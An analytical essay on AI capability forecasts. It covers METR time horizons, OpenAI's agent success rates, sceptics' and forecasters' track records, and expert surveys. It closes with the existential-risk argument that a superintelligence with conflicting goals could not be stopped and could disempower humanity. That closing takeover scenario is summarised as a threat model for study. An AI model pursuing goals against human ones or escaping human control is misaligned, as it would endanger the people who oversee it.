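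At this rate, the horizon doubles 12/3.6 = 3.33 times a year, which multiplies it by 2^3.33, or about 10. If a work week is 40 hours and the trend holds, the horizon would reach about 400 hours in November 2027 and 4,000 hours, or roughly two working years, in November 2028. This makes short forecasts less strange than they sound. But a two-year project differs from a one-week project in more than length. The person running it has to decide several times what to do next, and may not find out for months whether a decision was right.

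METR also tested judgement more directly. It asked models to score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people, and to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded.

Press accounts conflict on whether any model cleared the bar in the design task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which is compatible with the higher rating if a design can be barely acceptable without being one that METR wants to use. Both accounts describe the best models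 as far weaker on this work than on checkable tasks, but the ratings suggest that they improved a good deal within a year.

METR's tests of individual models show the same difference. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (METR, June 2026) reports results on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Anthropic's model solved some that no public model had solved, although it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and focused on the wrong information. METR judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

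Cindy Wu said that Patel's argument for recursive self-improvement left out the step of choosing a measure of success. A system that is excellent at improving its score on a measure may still waste a month if it chooses the wrong one.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

METR has to write tasks that an outsider can understand and a program can usually score. Researchers give AI messier tasks in their own work, and OpenAI has published figures on those tasks.

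OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

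In November, OpenAI released success rates for coding agents in its second *Research acceleration* post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks estimated to take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

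METR's formula can turn each month's pair of rates into rough horizons, if 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints) stand for the two groups of tasks:

| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% horizon hardly moved, but this result is much less certain because it depends on extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If it is right, agents became able to do many more long tasks but didn't become much more dependable on short ones.

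Success rates also varied widely between kinds of work. OpenAI estimated 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the researchers who used agents most were spending up to $23,000 a day on them. Presumably OpenAI considers that worthwhile even when many attempts fail. Researchers can discard a failed attempt if they can recognise it quickly.

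Researchers may also have changed what they delegate, so better models may not explain all of the rise from March to October. Suppose that in March 20% of delegated tasks were monitoring and the rest were difficult coding. At the October success rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for difficult coding, the average would be about 36%. If researchers then raised the share of monitoring to 40%, the average would rise to about 47% without any improvement in the agents.

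The change in tasks could also hide progress. OpenAI wrote in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If researchers assign harder work as the agents improve, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. OpenAI could separate changes in ability from changes in task difficulty by testing each new model on the same private sample of real tasks.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that figures like OpenAI's discredit the famous forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the 80% time horizons that AI achieves inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons he predicts from benchmarks. He makes these predictions by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon.

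The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. When Naam uses the original *AI 2027* scenario instead, the ratios are 111 and 114. He estimates that the best model available on 1 September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The two success rates EconoTimes reported suggest a similar figure for OpenAI, about 16 minutes.

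Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. He doesn't blame the forecasters, because they had no such data when they built their models, and he says many of their predictions have been stunningly accurate. But he thinks they should now rely on the new data.

In an addendum he answers three objections, one of which is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the comparison. This probably doesn't matter much, because METR's own result gives a similar gap. If β is 0.6, a 50% horizon of one work week corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, which is about 30 times 16 minutes.

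Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors, and Naam uses little of its data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. But his 33-fold ratio compares OpenAI's results with what benchmarks predict for the matching models, so a lead at Anthropic wouldn't explain it. Anthropic might still be further along in automating its own research. At the growth rate METR reports, a 33-fold lead would put Anthropic about 18 months ahead, which is hard to reconcile with both companies releasing proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day.

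The third and more serious objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible, perhaps because the data are missing or the idea is wrong. METR avoids most of this problem by checking its tasks beforehand. If 20% of real tasks were impossible, even a perfect AI would succeed only 80% of the time. If the share were 15%, OpenAI's agents would have completed 54% of the possible tasks of two to four hours and 41% of the longer ones. Repeating the calculation with those rates raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 34, which would roughly halve the gap, to a factor of about 15.

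The difference in speed between newcomers and experts could account for much of the rest. METR's task lengths are roughly the times taken by contractors, who needed 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know their projects well, its 16-minute task might take one of METR's contractors between 80 minutes and nearly 5 hours. The benchmark and the internal figures could then both be right, because they are based on different people's working times.

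That would justify METR's chart as a measurement, but not every forecast based on it. To automate its research, an AI company would have to replace experienced researchers who already know the project, not newcomers, so the internal horizon is the better guide to when it could do so. A forecaster who treats "one work week" as a week of an expert's work will expect automation too early.

How much too early a forecast is depends on how fast the internal horizon grows. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At METR's 3.6 months per doubling, the internal horizon will reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months, and at five months per doubling it will take just over two years. That delay would make a forecast for 2027 wrong but would matter little to one for 2035. If the internal 80% horizon is barely growing, as both Naam's comparison and the rough calculation suggest, any forecast that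 requires reliable AI researchers is much less credible, but four or seven months of data are too little to establish whether growth is that slow.

### Can AI improve where nobody can check the answer?

Models do much better on METR's software tasks than on its tests of judgement. Sceptics attribute this gap to reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can recognise success immediately. A company can run millions of attempts at a programming problem, but it may need a year to learn whether a research direction was a good one. On this view, models would improve quickly at mathematics and programming but slowly at deciding what to use them for.

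Epoch AI provides some support for this. It found that AI progress had recently sped up on three of four measures, but those three mostly concern programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, but the models had no external tools in that test, and Epoch AI had too little early data to rule out a speed-up.

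Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect human and organisational change to determine the pace of transformation. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. He welcomed METR's more creative tests and said researchers need to do much more of this work.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, disagrees about what the weak results mean. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse being worse at something with not getting better at it. His case is roughly:

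1. AI is improving quickly on nearly every task that anyone has measured, including those that are hard to check.
2. How easily someone can check a task is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on the harder cases, only more slowly.
3. Skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over to other tasks.
4. AI may also discover better ways of learning, and that search is itself probably a checkable task.

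Conclusion: judgement is only a couple of years behind and will catch up.

Todd's fourth step is essentially Patel's argument. The first can be examined directly, because he lists his evidence.

Todd's best example is about philosophical reasoning. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, collected more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, and compared the scores that models gave them with the scores that experts gave. The models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continued, they would match the experts in the first half of 2028. METR's test of philosophical arguments, which seems to be similar, also found that models are still worse than people, so Todd and METR agree about how models perform now.

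However, this test scores a model by its agreement with experts, so it can show that the model judges arguments as well as they do, but not that it judges them better. A superintelligence would have to judge them better, and showing that would require a different kind of test.

Todd also cites a test of research taste, a skill that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model largely depends on. In the test, an AI plans experiments to improve some result, such as another AI's performance at a particular job after further training. An AI with better taste needs less computing power to reach the same result. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026. This is good evidence that AI is getting better at choosing experiments, but the people who wrote the test had already chosen the goal, and Mythos 5 chose badly when METR left that choice to it.

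In law, Todd uses Harvey LAB, a set of realistic jobs for legal agents. GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%. That is rapid progress, but a lawyer would still have to redo about five jobs out of six.

His evidence from the market is a weaker sign of judgement. Spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026, and about a fifth of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, earning around 10% of the industry's revenue. But people may buy a book or a legal tool because it is cheap or well advertised, or because they don't know how it was made. The hedge-fund manager Ken Griffin's change of mind is more interesting. In January he called AI's output mostly "garbage", but four months later he said agents were doing in hours or days what people with doctorates in finance used to do in weeks or months.

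Todd is probably right that AI's judgement is improving. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations also improved within a year. He has less evidence that judgement will catch up soon. He can only cite tests of the kinds of judgement that someone has found a way to score, so his list may leave out other kinds. Those could be improving more slowly, or hardly at all, without any test showing it.

Even Todd's trend fits poorly with the most aggressive forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think AI will probably make human AI researchers redundant in 2027. If models match experts at judging conceptual arguments only in 2028, either AI research doesn't need much of that skill or the 2027 date is somewhat early. Todd does allow for faster progress if AI finds better learning algorithms within about a year, which would make the old trend irrelevant.

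### Does AI speed up AI research?

METR first tested AI's effect on real programming work in 2025, with experienced developers working on software they knew well. It randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. According to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, the models of early 2025 slowed the developers down by 19%. The developers believed AI had made them faster.

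The result is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR's follow-up in February 2026 produced the uplift estimates of 1.04x to 1.2x. The trial still gives reason to doubt people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, because developers got even the direction of the effect wrong.

In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of the company's staff gave little evidence about the overall risk from AI research. It criticised the sample size and the wording of the questions, and pointed out that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

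By November, METR had seen much more internal evidence and reached its estimate of a twofold acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because most of the key evidence is redacted. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that they existed and describe in general terms what they covered. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to put it together.

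The redactions make the estimate less useful to forecasters on either side. Sceptics can't show that the hidden evidence is weak, and forecasters who rely on it have to trust METR's judgement. That trust is reasonable up to a point, since METR has criticised Anthropic before. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum writer dprkay (2026) replotted the published benchmark scores and found that they also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. On this reading, AI could still be speeding up research, but part of the apparent acceleration would come from a step that Anthropic can't repeat every few months. A year at 1.63 times the old pace still brings about 20 months' worth of progress, compared with 24 months' worth at twice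 the old pace.

A twofold acceleration also falls short of fully automated research. Anthropic gave METR early access to Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2*, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

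Simple arithmetic shows how much the remaining human work could slow things down. If AI makes a share a of the research process k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

times as fast. Suppose that people spend a fifth of the process on judgement, such as deciding which results to pursue, and that AI makes everything else five times as fast. Research then speeds up by 1/(0.2 + 0.16), or 2.8 times. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the total could never exceed five times. OpenAI expects something like this at its own company, where it says that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress behind the rise in code and experiments.

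Forecasts of a rapid loop therefore depend heavily on how soon AI can take over the slow fifth of the work. If AI did half of that fifth instantly too, the maximum speedup would double from five times to ten.

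## The track records of forecasters and sceptics

Premise 4 of the sceptical argument, that the missing understanding won't arrive on the forecast schedule, is a prediction, like the forecasts it contradicts. One way to judge between them is to compare how well each side has predicted AI so far. Forecasts of AI's abilities should be judged separately from forecasts of jobs and social change, because people have often been right about one and wrong about the other.

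### Predictions that came too early

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) dates the remark to 1960, though writers more often cite his 1965 book. Either way, he was wrong by decades. According to the essay, Marvin Minsky thought in the 1970s that human-level machine intelligence was a few years away, and in 1993 Vernor Vinge expected a "technological singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, within 30 years.

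The essay concludes that people at the frontier of research vastly overestimate how fast the world can change. But a list of expired forecasts of human-level AI can only contain failures, because nobody built it by any of the deadlines. The list does show that eminent experts can be badly overconfident, since Simon said what machines *will* do, without qualification.

Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists was clearly wrong about jobs, but its claim about capability is harder to judge because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work.

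Company heads have also missed dates. A commenter on the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* recalls that Elon Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully autonomous driving was about a year away. The commenter also criticises Dario Amodei for saying in a 2023 interview that something like artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can) was two to three years away, and saying the same 20 months later. This criticism is less fair. In the interview, Amodei was describing a model that would seem like a well-educated person over an hour's conversation, and his forecast was about right if read that way.

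His suggestion in January 2026 that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do has so far proved less accurate. The six-month deadline passed in July. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the delegated tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, so the 12-month deadline looks very hard to meet. Anthropic has also forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance.

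Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a 2024 essay that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) checks eight of his main predictions against the evidence as of mid-2026. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, which is a mistake more about the industry than about what AI can do.

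### Predictions that came too late

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* grades the first 38 questions with known answers. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened in AI:

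| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because the same general advance in language models contributed to all of them. The table therefore records something closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' numbers would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' numbers about 1 in 500.

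The forecasters underestimated AI, but they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The forecasters also expected machines to remove about 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually removed.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. This somewhat supports the way AI forecasters work, though the institute notes that many of the questions were about things that change slowly, where extending a trend is hard to beat.

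Even people who follow AI closely have underestimated its progress. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which could solve 14 of the 19 longest tasks in METR's set at least some of the time. By 5 March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. In November, METR's estimate was about a work week, or 40 hours, so her January median appears to have been too low, but her revised guess may have been too high. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

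The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had a similar experience. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

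Not every group of forecasters guessed low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly junior and mostly expecting rapid progress, who predicted AI performance at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a set of machine-learning research problems, but were seven points too high on a programming benchmark and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity one.

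Their largest errors were about revenue and public opinion rather than test results. Although they were unusually bullish about AI, they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern about AI, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

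### What sceptics said language models couldn't do

Sceptics make fewer numerical forecasts, so their record is harder to grade. In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that making neural networks larger wouldn't produce trustworthy reasoning, and that AI needed to combine them with methods that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

The title was wrong as a forecast that progress was about to stall, but the argument held up better. Developers got much of the later progress from reinforcement learning and tool use as well as from size, and the proofs of 2026 relied on Lean, a symbolic system. Marcus can claim some credit for that, although a neural network came up with the ideas and Lean only checked them.

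A year later, in The New York Times, Noam Chomsky and two co-authors argued that the predictions of machine-learning systems would always be superficial and dubious. They suggested that such a system might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with him. Chatbots now explain the sentence correctly. People could at least test this claim and Bender and Koller's example of the bear, and both failed.

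Williams calls himself a sceptic about superintelligence, but he thinks responsible sceptics shouldn't deny what AI can already do or confidently declare a limit to its progress. He says believers seem to have forecast AI's capabilities better than many of their critics.

A sceptical forecast is most useful when it has a deadline. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) made about twenty predictions about what would or wouldn't be true at the end of 2027. He reasoned that people have two kinds of thinking. "Shallow" thinking covers recall and step-by-step logic, including arithmetic of any complexity. "Deep" thinking is the unconscious search that produces a new joke or a scientific idea. He thought LLMs were built only for shallow thinking, because they pass information forward through a fixed number of layers and can't go back to explore another path, except clumsily by writing out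 their reasoning.

With a year still to go, his list looks mixed:

- He predicted that AI would be unable to produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". The proofs of 2026 contradict this for mathematics. OpenAI set out to solve Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for the Riemann hypothesis, which is what Lunt called deep thinking.
- He predicted that people would broadly accept that LLMs had reached a plateau. There is no sign of that so far.
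- He predicted that AI would stay on task for much longer without supervision, mainly on simple and well-specified work. This has happened.
- He predicted that AI wouldn't fully automate AI research. This is still true.

Lunt said openly that he was guessing from his own experience as a programmer, and he accused the *AI 2027* scenario of hiding the same kind of guesswork behind 193 pages of analysis. For example, its forecasters gave a 30% chance that the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would be a scientific problem rather than an engineering one, and guessed that solving it would take five years at a human pace. Lunt asked why they hadn't chosen one month or a thousand years. That's a fair question about that step, but his own guesses have been less accurate than the scenario's where the outcomes are known.

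### *AI 2027* and its predecessor

Daniel Kokotajlo has been making such forecasts in public for longer than most. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a year-by-year scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander judges that it got nearly everything right up to early 2025, with three misses. Two events came earlier than Kokotajlo predicted. The US restricted chip exports to China in 2022 rather than 2024, and AI beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. The third miss was a prediction about society, a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, but Williams also says the scenario has held up surprisingly well.

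The later scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is much more ambitious. In it, an AI company fully automates its coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year, and AI has automated most of the economy by about 2029. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ because their uncertainty has a long tail, so someone can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still put more than half the probability on the years after it.

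Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the quantities they could measure. The scenario began in April 2025, and its rapid phase started about 21 months later. At 65% of that pace, the phase would start after about 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029 instead of December 2027.

The individual results behind that average varied widely. Scores on a leading programming benchmark were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the AI Futures Project's grading, the result for coding time horizons depended on which curve counted as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve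 the group had published, which contained an error.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmarks and data centres. On the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, how much AI speeds up AI research, progress had reached only 17% of the prediction. The project's side replied that revenue, which comes from customers paying for real use, had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

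In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It also admitted that China's government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described, and that its biggest error was in predicting public interest in AI, at least as measured by one poll. As with the 421 forecasters, its predictions about society were less accurate than those about capability. The group assigned all these grades to its own scenario and chose how to combine the measures, though it published the individual results.

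Their dates for AGI have moved a great deal. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the years by which two of its members gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, and the last row adds the changes that Kokotajlo and colleagues announced in April:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
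| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Newspapers misleadingly reported the forecast changes of 2025 as a retreat from a confident prediction of doom in 2027. Neither man had been confident, and the articles compared the most likely year in an old forecast with the median of a new one. But a sceptic can reasonably ask how much to trust a date that moves by four years in seven months, as Lifland's did.

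Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland changed his median five times, each time to an earlier year. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence should be about as likely to revise in one direction as the other, because otherwise the next change would be predictable. A run of five is short, but it suggests that he was reacting too slowly to AI progress. His revisions since then have gone both ways.

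In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again, to earlier dates. They concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of that size by November. Either these forecasters, whom sceptics call too optimistic, had underestimated AI's effect on progress, or METR's estimate is too high and they have overreacted to it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Dwarkesh Patel also shortened their forecasts, while many others remained sceptical.

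### What experts expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)'s 2025 survey had 475 respondents, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to The Decoder, 60% thought at least half of the methods would have to be symbolic to achieve humanlike reasoning.

The 76% figure comes from a question about scaling *current* approaches, though sceptics cite it as an expert verdict against short forecasts. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2030 because they think researchers, or AI systems doing research, will find better approaches. The survey is evidence against the view that bigger models are enough, but it provides little evidence about recursive self-improvement.

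Wording made an even greater difference in an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …* reports the results. The researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 when asked about unaided machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, but a 50% chance only by 2116 when asked the same about every *occupation*. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second event should come no later than the first, yet the researchers put it 69 years later. Forecasters and sceptics can therefore each cite a figure from this survey that supports their view.

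In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a more careful question, which defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the year by which experts give it a 50% chance is closer to 2057.

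That is a generation later than the AI Futures Project's dates and is the best current evidence that short forecasts are a minority view. But the survey closed in May, before the famous proofs and METR's November report. The panel expected models to end the year at roughly the level they had already reached on METR's tasks by May. Its median forecast for 80% success on eight-hour tasks was 2030, but the best models may have reached that level by November if the usual ratio between METR's 50% and 80% horizons still holds.

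The institute also reported that the average expert on the panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But according to the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), the survey had asked what percentage of the *panel* would describe progress as rapid. An expert could expect 23% of the panel to say so and be almost certain that the majority would not.

In autumn 2026, two founders of Google DeepMind gave much earlier dates. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. According to Digg, Shane Legg said on 25 November that he provisionally puts the chance of "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the cognitive things people typically can, arriving before 2028 at 65%. Both men gain if investors believe in rapid progress, but Legg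 can't have adjusted his view to the current boom, because in 2011 he was already predicting human-level AI for around 2028. Neither forecast is about superintelligence, which would have to be far more capable than the best people.

### First steps and moving goalposts

Sceptics and forecasters each accuse the other of a basic error in reasoning. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the forecasters' error the first-step fallacy, the assumption that early success at part of a problem must be a step towards solving all of it. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* makes the same point and lists as its first fallacy the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence.

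A monkey climbing a tree does get closer to the moon, and a chart of its height would show steady progress. The analogy is a good reply to anyone who treats a rising score as sufficient evidence, but it doesn't show that today's AI has the monkey's limitation. Deep Blue had it, because it could only play chess. The systems that proved theorems in 2026 came from the same families of models that write programs and answer letters, which looks more like progress towards general intelligence. Climbing well also doesn't make a monkey better at designing rockets, whereas on Patel's argument even a narrow AI researcher might design its successor.

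Forecasters complain that whenever AI does something people had thought required intelligence, sceptics decide that it didn't. Chess is the classic example. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, hardly anyone thought so.

People were reasonable to change their minds about chess, since they had learned that it could be played superbly without general intelligence and was therefore a poor test of it. Sceptics go wrong when they dismiss every test that AI passes and never name a result that would change their minds. Lunt wrote in 2025 that Olympiad problems need only recall and shallow thinking, although three years earlier superforecasters had thought an AI gold medal by 2025 very unlikely. But he also named a harder test, scientific breakthroughs,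 and gave a date. The criticism would apply to him if he now decided that proving the Riemann hypothesis had been shallow too.

Forecasters have changed their targets as well. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on time horizons until August 2026 and then gave more weight to coding uplift. Legg's "minimal" AGI is an easier target than the AGI in many earlier predictions. These changes make it harder to judge whether a forecast came true.

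### What a good record says about superintelligence

Two of the studies above give reasons to be cautious about forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon, even if the forecasters who make them have predicted AI's abilities better than most of their critics.

Among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the year's questions as those who expected it later. Evidence can favour one view over another only if the two views lead people to expect different results. Lifland and Ege Erdil, for instance, might correctly predict the same benchmark scores for next year and still disagree by decades about what those scores mean for general intelligence, so the scores would not favour either view.

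The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their beliefs about humanity's long-term risks. So a superforecaster's misjudgement of the Olympiad isn't a reason to assume they are wrong about everything else, and Kokotajlo's success with 2021–2025 doesn't guarantee that his forecast for 2027 is accurate.

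The parts of his scenarios that can be graded so far also cover a period that was easier to forecast. Until 2026, a forecaster could do well by assuming that AI would keep improving roughly as it had been. The step to superintelligence in *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research many times over, and past forecasts can't show whether that will happen.

Predictions that LLMs are about to stall, or that they can't produce new ideas, have failed repeatedly, which counts against sceptics who expect the forecasts to fail for those reasons. Mitchell's claim that abilities are uneven still stands, as does Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation that society will change more slowly than the technology. Forecasters have been least accurate about social change, where they underestimated revenue and overestimated public alarm.

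Two conflicting predictions can soon be tested directly. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to make human AI researchers redundant in 2027, while Lunt predicts that AI still won't outperform most of them at the end of that year.

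## How the sceptical position compares with the existential-risk view

Many people who expect superintelligence soon also fear it. The existential-risk view holds that superintelligent AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that this possibility should guide action now. The view has reached mainstream politics. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence warning about "the risk of extinction from AI". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil recount in *AI going rogue?* (2026) that a speech to the European Parliament soon echoed the warning.

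Most of the argument for existential risk doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives, so a sceptic who shows that the forecasts are too early hasn't answered most of it.

### Why people think superintelligence could be fatal

The two best-known statements of the argument are Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Bostrom treats catastrophe as a serious danger that careful work might avert, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it nearly certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods. Their shared argument is roughly:

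1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. They may do so soon, before anyone knows how to give it the goals they intend.
3. Its goals need not match human ones.
4. If its goals conflict with human ones, people could not stop it.

Conclusion: building a superintelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

The human brain is evidence for the first premise. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a critical talk about Bostrom's book, describes his starting point as the observation that thinking minds exist. If one arrangement of matter can think, others probably can too, and some may do it better. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor completes about two billion cycles a second.

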